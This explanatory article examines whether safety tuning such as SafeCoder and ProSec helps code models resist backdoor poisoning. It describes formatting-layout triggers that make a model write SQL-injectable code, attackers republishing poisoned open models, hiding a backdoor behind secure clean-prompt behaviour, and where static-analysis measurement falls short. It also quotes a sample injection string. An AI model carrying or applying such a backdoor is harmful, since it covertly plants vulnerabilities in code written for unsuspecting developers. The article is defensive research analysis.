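# Does safety tuning protect code models against backdoor poisoning?

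## What is a backdoor in a code model, and what would it mean for alignment to defend against it?

A code model is a language model that writes and edits computer programs. Developers use one as autocomplete in an editor, as a chat assistant, or as an agent that changes whole files. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt has a particular feature, called the trigger. In a code model, the planted behaviour is usually writing insecure code.

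Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, reviewed 68 papers on attacks against such models and on defences. Most of the backdoor defences they describe look for outliers in the training set, delete them, and train the model again. Alignment, meaning training that brings a model's behaviour into line with what its developers intend, might offer another defence. Developers already do much safety tuning, which is further training, after the initial stage, to make outputs safe. Some of it teaches a model to decline harmful requests (refusal training), and some teaches it to write code without known weaknesses when the request is innocent (secure-code tuning). If this tuning also weakened backdoors, developers would get that protection with almost no extra work.

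### How a code model is trained, and where poison can enter

In pretraining, a code model adjusts its weights to predict what comes next in a very large body of source code, so it picks up the good and bad habits of the programmers who wrote that code. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, then trains it on requests paired with suitable answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes passing unit tests as a common source of reward for code. Preference tuning is similar but uses comparisons between answers.

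*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft trained the model behind Copilot's inline suggestions. Microsoft used supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning in which another language model passed or failed each suggestion on criteria including correctness, necessity, ordering, validity and completeness. This kind of reward makes suggestions useful, but it affects security only to the extent that the grader treats security weaknesses as errors. A long post-training pipeline is therefore not in itself evidence of heavy safety tuning.

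Poisoned data can enter a model's training at several points. Pretraining data come largely from public repositories, and *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) warns that unsanitised code from GitHub can carry security weaknesses into a model's output even when nobody intends it. An attacker can publish such code on purpose and hope that a scraper collects it. Poisoned examples can also be planted in a fine-tuning set, which is far smaller, so each one makes up a larger share of the data. Or an attacker can bypass the developer by downloading an open model, fine-tuning it on poisoned examples, and publishing the result as a helpful coding assistant. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) assumes this last kind of attacker.

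*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks in which the victim trains on poisoned data from attacks in which the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model. This matters for any claim about defence, because an attacker who controls the training can use as many poisoned examples as they like and check the result before release.

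### A worked example

Suppose a programmer at a web shop asks a model to complete a function that looks up a customer's orders by email address. Either of these lines would do the job:

```
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = %s", (email,))
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '%s'" % email)
```

The upper line sends the query and the address to the database separately, and the database library treats the address only as data. The lower line pastes the address into the text of the query. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address, the condition becomes true for every row and the query returns every customer's orders. This weakness is SQL injection, entry CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The safe and unsafe forms can look very similar. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* includes a version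 that passes the value separately but is still vulnerable because the programmer put quotation marks around the placeholder.

A backdoored model could also write the safe line for almost everyone but the unsafe one when the surrounding file has a certain layout, such as the spacing that a particular automatic formatter produces. Programmers whose editors run that formatter would set off the trigger without typing anything unusual.

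An ordinary unit test calls the function with a normal address and checks that it returns the right orders, so both lines pass. *CWEval* (2025) notes that people easily spot and discard generated code that does not work, but often miss weaknesses in working code. A security test could catch the lower line, but only if the tester gives the model a file containing the trigger. General coding benchmarks don't help much either. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the poisoned models of Tran and colleagues solved 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points fewer problems on the first attempt than the original model. Someone who had the original to compare with might find the larger drop suspicious, but it would not show them that the problem was in a database query.

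### Attack success rate, clean-prompt rate and trigger gap

An evaluator measures a backdoor by running the model on prompts with and without the trigger and counting how often the target weakness appears. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the model does what the attacker wants, here writing code open to SQL injection. The clean-prompt rate is the share of untriggered prompts that produce the same weakness. The trigger gap is the ASR minus the clean-prompt rate, in percentage points.

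Take 100 triggered prompts and 100 clean ones, with invented results. The model writes injectable code on 72 of the triggered prompts and on 9 of the clean ones:

- attack success rate = 72/100 = 72%
- clean-prompt rate = 9/100 = 9%
- trigger gap = 72 − 9 = 63 percentage points

A second model that writes vulnerable code for 72% of prompts with the trigger and 65% of clean prompts has the same attack success rate, but a gap of only 7 points. It writes database queries badly with or without the trigger, so it is hardly backdoored. The clean-prompt rate is rarely zero, because models also learn from insecure code that nobody planted. The survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* cites an evaluation in which about 40% of Copilot's output was vulnerable.

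The gap should also be compared with an unpoisoned model's, because a trigger such as code layout can shift a model's behaviour slightly without any poisoning. In one SQL-injection test by Tran and colleagues, the unpoisoned model had a gap of about minus nine points. The sample of 100 prompts of each kind is also small. If the prompts are independent, sampling error alone is roughly ten points either way on the gap of 63, and about fifteen on the difference between two models' gaps. With samples of this size, finding that a heavily tuned model is eight points more resistant is little evidence of a real difference.

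The clean-prompt rate also differs from clean performance, Fendley and colleagues' term for how well the poisoned model does its normal work on unpoisoned inputs. A model can keep its benchmark score while its clean-prompt rate rises.

### How CodeQL labels outputs, and what it gets wrong

Most experiments use a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, to count insecure completions because there are thousands to check. The analyser is usually GitHub's CodeQL. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), CodeQL turns source code into a database that includes a map of how data move through the program, then runs queries on it, each written to find a particular kind of weakness.

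For the web shop, the SQL-injection query looks for a path from a value that an outsider controls to a call that executes a database query. It has to follow the value even when the code changes it. In the example `y = x + 1` from GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, `y` is tainted if `x` is untrusted, even though their values differ. Pasting an untrusted email address into a string taints the string in the same way, so only the lower line gets an alert.

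CodeQL's map of a program is incomplete. GitHub's documentation lists three sources of difficulty: library functions whose source is unavailable, behaviour determined only at run time, and cases where two names refer to the same object. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) also point out in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* that CodeQL's rules do not cover every CWE. In a small sample they checked by hand, CodeQL caught 2 of the 21 vulnerable outputs in their table and raised no false alarms.

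A larger check gives a less extreme but still poor result. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), trained reviewers labeled 1,080 Python samples written by GPT-4o. They judged 61% secure, while CodeQL passed 80%. CodeQL found about a third of the vulnerable samples (recall 0.34), and about two thirds of its alerts were right (precision 0.67). By contrast, *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that a hand check of 40 outputs disagreed with CodeQL on only three, two of them missed weaknesses and one a false alarm. The results probably differ because of the choice of tasks. The smaller check used a benchmark whose CodeQL queries people had already inspected, while the larger one covered a wide range of weaknesses. SQL injection within a single file is probably among the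 easier cases, and GitHub rates the precision of that query as high.

If CodeQL made errors at the same rates on triggered and clean outputs, the errors would only shrink the measured gap between their vulnerability rates. With the error rates that Firouzi and Ghafari found, a true gap of 63 points would be measured as about 15. In backdoor experiments, the error rates probably differ between the two groups. Tran and colleagues used CodeQL to select their vulnerable training examples, so their backdoor produces patterns that CodeQL recognises, while accidental weaknesses on clean prompts can take forms it misses. That would make the measured gap too large. Existing attacks designed to get past static analysers would make it too small.

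Broken code is a separate problem, and it may be a worse one for judging defences. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), a study of C and C++ programs, CodeQL could analyse only files that compiled. An empty function, however, passes as perfectly secure. Dai and colleagues examined cases where four methods for securing generated code had turned working but insecure programs into secure but broken ones. Each method had simply deleted the relevant code in at least 60% of its cases.

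Suppose a tuning method leaves half of the shop model's 100 triggered outputs unable to compile, and CodeQL flags 36 of the 50 that remain. The attack success rate falls from 72% to 36% if the evaluator divides by all 100 prompts, but it is still 72% among the outputs that compile. Tran and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tried a secure-coding method on their poisoned models. The share of compilable code dropped from 99% to 53%, and they attributed the lower attack success rate to that drop.

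### Before the poison, after it, or in the same data

"Safety tuning defends against backdoors" can describe three different sequences of events.

In prior safety tuning, the developer safety-tunes the model before it is poisoned. The poisoning can happen when an attacker downloads a tuned open model and fine-tunes it on bad examples, or when a company adapts a tuned model to its own codebase without knowing that somebody has tampered with the examples. The experiment tests whether the earlier tuning gives the model any resistance to the poisoning.

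If safety tuning comes after the poisoning, the model already has the backdoor, perhaps from scraped code in pretraining. The tuning then has to undo something the model has learned. Success would not show whether the same tuning, done before the poisoning, would have kept the backdoor out.

The third possibility is that the safety-tuning data are themselves poisoned. Fendley and colleagues describe instruction tuning as a direct attack surface. In one study they reviewed, just 100 to 500 slanted answers shifted a model's political leaning on topics well beyond those the answers covered. When the tuning data are poisoned, more tuning can increase exposure. If one example in a thousand is poisoned, expanding the dataset from 10,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 100.

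A single model can go through all of these in turn, which is one reason a label such as "heavily aligned" is not very informative without the order of training.

### Three meanings of "defends"

Even with the order fixed, a defence might achieve at least three things. It might lower the final attack success rate, so that if two models receive the same poison and the same training, the more heavily tuned one writes insecure code less often when the trigger is present. It might raise the poison budget, the number of poisoned examples the attacker has to get into training. Or it might make the backdoor easier to remove afterwards. Fendley and colleagues call the matching measures attack success rate, efficiency and persistence, and define persistence as the attack success rate that remains after some change to the poisoned model, such as further fine-tuning.

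Safety tuning can increase the number of poisoned examples an attack needs without lowering its success rate when poison is plentiful. Suppose a lightly tuned model reaches a 50% attack success rate with 40 poisoned examples and a heavily tuned one needs 160, but both reach 95% with 1,000. An accurate experiment run only at 1,000 examples would find no protection, while an equally accurate one run at 80 would find a lot. Fendley and colleagues note that attack success often levels off as the share of poison grows, so a test run after that point cannot detect a change in the number of examples needed.

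How much it matters that an attack needs more poisoned examples depends on the attacker. Having to place four times as many could decide whether the attack succeeds for someone trying to slip them into a scraped corpus or a vetted fine-tuning set. It would make little difference to an attacker who trains the model themselves. For example, Tran and colleagues used between 13,638 and 32,706 training samples for each weakness, half of them poisoned.

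Ease of removal takes the most work to test. The experimenter has to plant equally strong backdoors in a lightly tuned and a heavily tuned model, apply the same clean-up to both, and compare how often the backdoors still work. Two backdoors that both worked 95% of the time before the clean-up might work 10% and 90% of the time afterwards, and the experimenter could not have predicted this difference from the first two kinds of measurement.

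## How is a code model safety-tuned, and how heavily were the tested models tuned?

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as "write a program that encrypts every file on someone else's computer and demands payment". Secure-code tuning uses requests with no harmful intent, such as "complete this function so that it returns a customer's orders, given an email address". The right answer there is a working function that passes the address to the database separately from the query.

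Refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests. A request for a function that looks up orders is harmless, but the answer can still be insecure because of a few characters in the code. A model that refuses to write ransomware can therefore still write that function insecurely. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes working but insecure code as the easiest output for a model trained on public repositories.

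He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, found that ordinary instruction tuning does little to make generated code more secure. Across six open models, 56% to 67% of the programs were secure after pretraining alone, and 59% to 70% after instruction tuning. No model gained more than ten percentage points. Asking for secure code in the prompt did not help much either. Their explanation is that existing tuning has addressed problems such as toxic language but neglected code security.

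The instruction data in that experiment were ordinary coding exercises and chat conversations, so it did not directly test heavy refusal training. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) provides more suggestive evidence. After secure-code tuning, StarCoder2, a much smaller open model, wrote more secure code on a security benchmark than the frontier models of the time. Developers of frontier models generally do a lot of refusal training, but it had not made their models' code as secure as the tuned StarCoder2's.

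### Supervised tuning on secure and insecure pairs

SafeCoder, a method by He and colleagues, adds secure-code tuning to ordinary instruction tuning. For training data, they started with 145 million GitHub commits, which are recorded changes to software projects. They filtered these by keyword and size of change, which left about 150,000 possible security fixes. They then ran CodeQL on the code before and after each change and kept the changes that removed every alert for a weakness. After rebalancing, they had 465 pairs of functions, each with an insecure and a fixed version, and an older dataset brought the total to 1,268. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote a request that both versions would satisfy, with no mention of security.

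For the web shop, a pair might consist of the two query lines shown earlier. SafeCoder compares the two programs token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and trains only on the tokens that differ, about 9% of a program on average. If *P* is the probability that the model gives to a token, the loss is:

- −log *P* for each differing token in the secure program
- −log(1 − *P*) for each differing token in the insecure program

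Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. An insecure token adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.1, so the model learns to avoid such tokens. The training run mixes these pairs with five or twelve times as much ordinary instruction data to keep the model useful for other work.

Both parts of the method make the model's code more secure. StarCoder-1B, a small code model, produced secure code 92% of the time when trained with the full method. The rate fell to 80% when He and colleagues trained on all the tokens instead of only the differing ones, and to 87% when they left out the penalty on insecure tokens.

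SafeCoder raised the share of secure programs to between 89% and 93% on all six models, in a test of 60 coding tasks with 100 programs per task. This is a large gain, but some of it may come from the models learning to avoid patterns that CodeQL recognises, because CodeQL both selected the training pairs and scored the test. The percentages also exclude programs that did not parse or compile.

### Preference tuning on vulnerable and fixed code

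SafeCoder has to run during instruction tuning, which is inconvenient for developers whose models have already gone through several later stages. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a separate stage at the end.

Their method needs insecure code to correct, but only about 0.7% of the instructions in an ordinary dataset lead the model to write any. They therefore had another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, write innocent-sounding coding tasks in which a given weakness is an easy mistake. The model to be tuned answers each task several times, and a static analyser flags the insecure answers. The same model then tries to repair its insecure code using the analyser's warning. If the repair passes the analyser, the repaired and insecure versions become a training pair, with the repaired version marked as better.

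This works because a model can often repair a weakness once someone points it out, even though it makes the same mistake when nobody mentions it. The model already has much of the knowledge it needs, and the tuning changes what it writes by default. Xu and colleagues use repairs rather than any answer that raises no alert, because some such answers avoid the dangerous operation. For example, a program that runs one fixed command raises no alert, but the model learns nothing from it about handling a command that a user typed.

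The loss they use by default, called SimPO, compares the two answers in a pair. For a request *x*, a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*, it is:

```
loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|)·log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|)·log π(y_l|x) − γ )
```

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives the whole answer, and |*y*| is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by the length gives an average per token, so longer answers are not at a disadvantage. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, β sets how strongly differences count, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should score higher. The loss is high until the model gives the repaired code a clearly higher average probability per token than the insecure code.

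Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.5 for the repaired query and −0.4 for the insecure one, so the model gives the insecure query a slightly higher probability per token. With Xu and colleagues' settings of β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, the bracket is 1.5 × (−0.1) − 0.5 = −0.65, and the loss is 1.07. If training raises the repaired query's average to −0.3 and lowers the insecure query's to −0.9, the bracket becomes 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.51.

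A model trained only on these pairs might start adding security checks where they make no sense. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues include a second set of pairs with ordinary requests, which mark the ordinary answer as better than the security-hardened one.

Xu and colleagues tested the tuned models on 694 prompts from PurpleLlama, a benchmark of requests that tend to provoke insecure code. The share of insecure code fell from 51% to 33% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and from 52% to 26% for the instruction-tuned version of Meta's CodeLlama-7B. It fell by 7 to 12 points for three other models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, which went from 53% to 41%. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* reports that another preference method cut the share of insecure files by 31% for one model and 64% for another.

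Both research groups tuned CodeLlama-7B, and their figures for the share of insecure code differ widely:

| Tuning of CodeLlama-7B | He and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 43% | – |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 33% | 52% |
| Instruction tuning with SafeCoder | 9% | 43% |
| Ordinary instruction tuning, then ProSec | – | 26% |

After tuning with SafeCoder, 9% of the generated code is insecure in the developers' own test and 43% in the PurpleLlama test. The ordinary instruction tuning differed between the two experiments, but most of the gap probably comes from the test prompts. SafeCoder's developers, He and colleagues, wrote test tasks for the weaknesses covered in their training data, whereas SafeCoder was not developed for PurpleLlama's tasks.

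A third way to tune a model for secure code is reinforcement learning, with a reward that falls when a detector finds a vulnerability. Xu and colleagues left this approach to future work, and a later method, SecCoderX, uses it.

### Does the learned security survive a change of wording?

In January 2026, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues tested three secure-code methods by making small changes to the prompt, in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*. They tested the released SafeCoder version of CodeLlama-7B; SVEN, which puts a learned sequence of numbers in front of the prompt without changing the model's weights; and PromSec, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt given to a commercial model. SafeCoder is the most relevant of the three to alignment because only it changes the model.

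GPT-4o made the changes, which affected only the natural-language comments around the code. One change turned security advice into its opposite, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". Another rephrased the instruction as an informal question from a beginner. Two more removed nearly all of the comments. Scored by CodeQL, as in the original SafeCoder test, the share of secure code changed as follows:

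| Prompt | SafeCoder, secure code |
|---|---|
| Original | 89.0% |
| Security advice reversed | 80.6% |
| Beginner's question | 86.3% |
| One comment left | 86.8% |
| One comment left, as a question | 86.4% |

SVEN was more fragile. On one model, its rate started at 93.7% and fell by 13 points with reversed advice and by 9 points with the beginner's question.

Tessa and colleagues conclude that these methods learn surface patterns instead of the principles of security. Their results for SafeCoder support a milder conclusion. A comment to disable validation is an instruction to write insecure code, so a model that follows it may still have learned the principles of security. The beginner's question is a fairer test because it only rewords the request, and SafeCoder lost less than three points on it.

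A second experiment looks much worse for SafeCoder. Tessa and colleagues gave the models 67 Python completion tasks, with unit tests that check both function and security, and collected ten answers to each. Of the expected SafeCoder answers, 65% passed CodeQL but only 3% passed the unit tests. With the beginner's question, these figures fell to 37% and 1.3%.

Much of that fall happened because the model more often wrote nothing. It produced 73% of the expected answers before the change and 46% after it. Of the answers it did produce, CodeQL passed about 88% before the change and 82% after. The 3% is also hard to interpret, because Tessa and colleagues did not run CodeLlama-7B without SafeCoder on the same tasks. That model is small and solves only about a third of the HumanEval problems on its first attempt, so it might have failed most of these tasks even without SafeCoder.

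The paper's headline figures for code that is both secure and functional are also inconsistent with its unit-test results. An answer should count only if it passes every analyser and the unit tests, so the combined rate can't be higher than the unit-test rate. Yet the paper reports 10.2% for SafeCoder on the combined measure and 3.0% on the unit tests alone. The combined rates are better left out of any argument about how robust these methods are.

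In a different test, He and colleagues gave four models tasks involving weaknesses absent from the SafeCoder training data. Compared with ordinary instruction tuning, the share of secure code changed by −4, +1, −0.5 and +10 points. So SafeCoder training seems to hold up fairly well when the wording changes, but mostly fails to carry over to weaknesses the model was not trained on. A model tuned heavily against weak encryption keys could be no better than before at writing secure database queries.

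### What is on record for the poisoned models

Tran and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a code model from Alibaba. They also poisoned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. They attribute a weaker result in one of their attacks to Qwen2.5-Coder's "rigorous alignment". They describe Llama 3.3 as "heavily fine-tuned for safety". Their main text gives no such description of the DeepSeek model.

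For Qwen2.5-Coder, Tran and colleagues cite the developers' *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which describes extensive tuning after pretraining. The developers fine-tuned the model on tens of millions of simple instruction examples, then on millions of better ones, and finished with preference tuning. For self-contained problems, they chose between two answers by checking whether the code passed generated tests. For more complicated code, another language model judged which answer was better.

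None of these steps is a safety stage. The checklist for instruction examples includes relevance, difficulty, correctness, clarity, comments and teaching value, but nothing on vulnerabilities. The static checks look for code that does not parse. As the web shop example showed, a query vulnerable to injection passes an ordinary unit test, so test-based preference tuning would not discourage it. The account of post-training does not mention refusal training or secure-code tuning, and the table of contents has no section on either.

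The model could still have received some safety tuning. The preference stage included general data that Hui and colleagues do not describe, which may have contained refusals. The language model used as a judge may also sometimes have rated the safer of two queries higher. But Hui and colleagues document heavy tuning for useful and correct code, and "rigorous alignment" is a fair description only if alignment means following coding instructions well.

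The unpoisoned model doesn't seem unusually good at avoiding SQL injection either. On clean prompts from Tran and colleagues' generated test sets, it wrote code open to SQL injection 19% of the time. The rate was 29% for path traversal, which lets an outsider reach files they shouldn't, and under 2% for improper input validation. If Alibaba had trained the model specifically against injectable queries, its SQL injection rate would probably be lower.

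For Llama 3.3, by contrast, the label "heavily fine-tuned for safety" has some basis if it refers to harmful requests, because Xu and colleagues cite Meta's technical report on Llama 3 as an example of post-training for general safety. But neither the label nor the citation shows how much of this tuning Llama 3.3 received, or whether any of it concerned insecure code written for innocent users.

Meta's published measurements, though from an earlier release, give reason to doubt its models' code security. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), the largest Llama 3 model wrote insecure code in 31% of autocomplete tests and 39% of tests with instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had similar rates, 30% and 35%. Meta recommended Code Shield, a filter that checks a model's output for insecure code. The filter can protect users of a finished product, but it is separate from the model's weights, so someone who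 downloads the weights and fine-tunes them gets none of its protection.

The DeepSeek model was made by distillation, which means that developers trained a smaller model (a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters) on the output of a larger one (DeepSeek-R1). A distilled model can inherit refusals if the training answers contain them, or good security practices if the larger model follows them. Its safety tuning therefore depends on what those answers contained, as well as on any stage that DeepSeek labelled as safety training. Tran and colleagues do not say how heavily tuned they consider the model, so it is a poor reference point for comparison with the other two.

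### Ways to measure "heavier"

The number of training examples is one measure of how heavily a model was safety-tuned, but only if the examples are about security. Qwen2.5-Coder had millions of examples and SafeCoder added 1,268, but only SafeCoder's were about security. The quality of the security examples also matters. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, 40.8% of the code Phi-3-mini wrote was initially insecure. Tuning on SafeCoder's dataset lowered this to 33.1%, while tuning on an equally large sample of Xu and colleagues' own data lowered it to 28.9%. Tuning on their full dataset, about seven times as large, lowered it to 25.0%, so using better examples helped about as much as using seven times as many.

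The number of training steps, or weight updates, has a similar weakness as a measure of tuning. Xu and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini for 1,500 steps and CodeLlama-7B for 400, with the same number of pairs per step. But insecure code fell by 17 points for Phi-3-mini and by 26 for CodeLlama-7B. Counting steps makes sense when the model and data stay the same, such as when comparing saved copies from one training run.

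A more direct approach is to measure how often the finished model writes insecure code on clean prompts. Anyone with access to the model can do this, even if the developer has published nothing about its training. The result depends heavily on the test, though. The unpoisoned Qwen model's SQL injection rate was 19% on generated programs but 3% on real programs with database queries. Rates are comparable only if they come from the same prompts and analyser, and they need to be reported with a score for working code. When Xu and colleagues kept just a tenth of the pairs that protect ordinary coding, insecure code fell to 6%, but the model could no longer do most of its coding tasks.

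The insecure-code rate also measures how a model behaves, not how much safety tuning it received. In He and colleagues' test, Phi-2 wrote secure code 67% of the time and Llama-2-7B 56% before any instruction tuning, so pretraining alone can make one model look more security-tuned than another. For refusal training, the equivalent measure would be the share of harmful requests that the model declines. A model can score high on refusals and low on secure code, so the order of two models on a single scale from "lightly aligned" to "heavily aligned" may depend on which measure is used.

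Tran and colleagues do not use any of these measures to rank their models by alignment, so the labels "strongly aligned" and "heavily fine-tuned for safety" rest on reputation. The models also differ in size, developer, pretraining data and purpose. If one is harder to poison, any of these differences could be the reason, and for Qwen2.5-Coder the published training record gives little reason to credit safety tuning instead.

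## Why might safety tuning resist a backdoor, and why might it not?

Safety tuning done before the poisoning could help because the model starts out less likely to write insecure code, so the poisoned examples have to change it further. Tuning done afterwards may overwrite what the model learned from the poisoned examples.

There is some support for both possibilities. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) studies how the starting model affects reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce answers that the model already writes. In one environment, two base models of about seven billion parameters learned to exploit the reward in harmful ways, while chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. The paper attributes this difference to safety training, but chat models have usually had ordinary instruction tuning too. The direction of the effect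 also depended on the environment's design.

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data overwrites a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Training then ends at that point wherever it started, and the model there has no backdoor because the data is clean. The loss of a large neural network isn't bowl-shaped, so the proof doesn't cover code models.

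Safety tuning might not remove a backdoor because the developer doesn't know the trigger, so the safety data will rarely include it. If the trigger is the layout that one formatter produces, a set of secure-code examples might include a few files with that layout by chance, or none. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) gives an early version of this argument. Clean inputs do not activate the neurons that carry a backdoor, so fine-tuning on clean inputs hardly changes those neurons. The paper proposes deleting the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tuning. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) also found that ordinary fine-tuning often failed to remove a backdoor, even with all the available clean data. Both papers deal with classifiers, which are much simpler than code models.

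### A toy model of the poison's job

A model with two adjustable numbers is enough to show how these arguments fit together. It is an illustration, and none of its figures are measurements. Let *p* be the probability that the model writes insecure code:

```
p = σ(b + w·t)        σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Here *t* is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. In the score *z* = *b* + *w*·*t*, *b* sets the clean-prompt rate and *w* is the amount the trigger adds. Inverting the formula gives the score for a particular probability *p*: *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

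Suppose a lightly tuned model writes insecure code on 10% of clean prompts. Then *b* = ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.2. An attack success rate of 95% needs a score of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9, so the poison has to raise *w* from zero to about 5.1. For a heavily tuned model that writes insecure code on 1% of clean prompts, *b* = ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.6, and *w* has to reach about 7.5. Prior tuning therefore makes the backdoor harder to implant but does not limit its success rate, because some value of *w* gives 95% whatever the value of *b*.

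The price rises by less than the change in *w* suggests, because the attacker pays in training examples. For a triggered prompt with an insecure answer, the usual loss and its gradient are:

```
L = −ln p
dL/dz = −(1 − p)
dL/dw = −(1 − p)·t = −(1 − p)        since t = 1
```

Each training step moves *w* in proportion to 1 − *p*, which starts at 0.90 for the lightly tuned model and 0.99 for the heavily tuned one. The more confidently a model avoids insecure code, the more each poisoned example moves *w*, so the heavily tuned model covers most of the extra distance quickly.

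Assume that the attacker also includes clean prompts with secure answers, as Tran and colleagues did, and that these hold *b* where it is. Call one unit of training the amount that would move *w* by 1 if the gradient stayed at its maximum size of 1. Adding up the small steps from a score *z₀* to a score *z₁* gives a total of (*z₁* + e^*z₁*) − (*z₀* + e^*z₀*) units. To reach 95%, the lightly tuned model needs 24.0 units and the heavily tuned one 26.5, only about a tenth more. The difference is much larger early on:

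| Units of poison training | Attack success, lightly tuned | Attack success, heavily tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 49% | 15% |
| 10 | 86% | 80% |
| 24 | 95% | 94% |

The defender is better off if the poison works through reinforcement learning, for instance because someone has tampered with the grader. If insecure code earns a reward of 1 and secure code earns 0, the average reward on triggered prompts is *p*, and its gradient is *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.09 for the lightly tuned model and 0.01 for the heavily tuned one, so the first updates are about nine times smaller after heavy tuning. The argument from starting probability is therefore stronger when the model has to come up with the insecure code itself than when the attacker supplies it, as in supervised fine-tuning.

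### Tuning the toy model after the poison

Now take the lightly tuned model with its backdoor in place, so *b* = −2.2 and *w* = 5.1, and train it on clean prompts with secure answers:

```
L = −ln(1 − p)
dL/dz = p
dL/db = p
dL/dw = p·t = 0        since t = 0
```

The gradient on *w* is exactly zero, so this training never changes the trigger's own weight. But the score on triggered prompts also depends on *b*, so training on clean data can still weaken the backdoor. If tuning lowers *b* from −2.2 to −4.6, the score on triggered prompts falls from 2.9 to about 0.5, and the attack success rate falls from 95% to about 63%.

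However, the gradient on *b* equals the clean-prompt rate, which shrinks as the tuning succeeds. It falls from 0.10 at the start to 0.01 when *b* reaches −4.6, which takes about 93 units of training. To bring attack success down to 10%, *b* has to fall to −7.3, which takes about 1,540 units. By then the model writes insecure code on roughly one clean prompt in 1,500, so nearly all of the training is on answers that are already secure. Late in tuning, *b* falls logarithmically with the amount of training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a roughly logarithmic decline in attack success during continued pretraining of a poisoned model on clean text, although that backdoor switched the output language and did not involve code security.

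A backdoored model that behaves better on clean prompts is even harder to clean up. Starting values of *b* = −4.6 and *w* = 7.5 also give 95% attack success, but a clean-prompt rate of only 1%. The same 93 units then reduce attack success only to 91%. Heavy prior tuning could produce a model like this, as could an attacker who adds plenty of secure answers to clean prompts. Attackers have a good reason to do that because it hides the backdoor.

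If the defender's data contain the trigger, *t* = 1 and the gradient is 0.95 on both *b* and *w*. About 7 units of training then reduce attack success to 10%, compared with 1,540 units on clean prompts.

### Where the toy model fails

Real prompts don't divide neatly into *t* = 0 and *t* = 1. A file in the trigger's layout has nearly everything else in common with a file in another layout, and an ordinary file may happen to follow some of the same spacing rules. When Tran and colleagues plotted their poisoned models' internal activations, they saw no separation between triggered and clean prompts in the early layers and only a slight one further in. (The separation must exist somewhere, since the models behave so differently on the two.)

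Partial overlap helps the defender. Suppose clean prompts have *t* = 0.2, with *b* and *w* adjusted so that the rates before tuning are still 10% and 95%. Training on clean prompts now lowers *w* a little as well. When the clean-prompt rate reaches 1%, attack success has fallen to 54% instead of 63%.

A more serious problem is that a neural network has no separate *b* and *w*. The fall from 95% to 63% depends on the assumption that whatever makes clean answers more secure also acts on triggered ones. A real model could learn to write secure queries in a way that the trigger bypasses. The toy model also has only one *b*, whereas a code model may have something like one for each weakness, since SafeCoder's training carried over poorly to new weaknesses.

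*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the route a backdoor takes through a model. In the eight-billion-parameter model they studied, three Latin words switch the output from English to French. Probes trained to recognise French in the model's activations classified the triggered text as English through much of the middle of the network. Yet disrupting the signal at any layer disabled the trigger, so the signal was present in a form the probes missed. The final layer then turned it into French output, in the same way as it does the signal from natural French.

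Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the trigger's signal runs at right angles to the model's normal representation of French. Their evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the probes missed the signal, because the normal direction was poorly defined in the layers concerned. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) puts more emphasis on shared components, reporting that some attention heads, which move information between words, respond both to triggers and to natural text in the output language.

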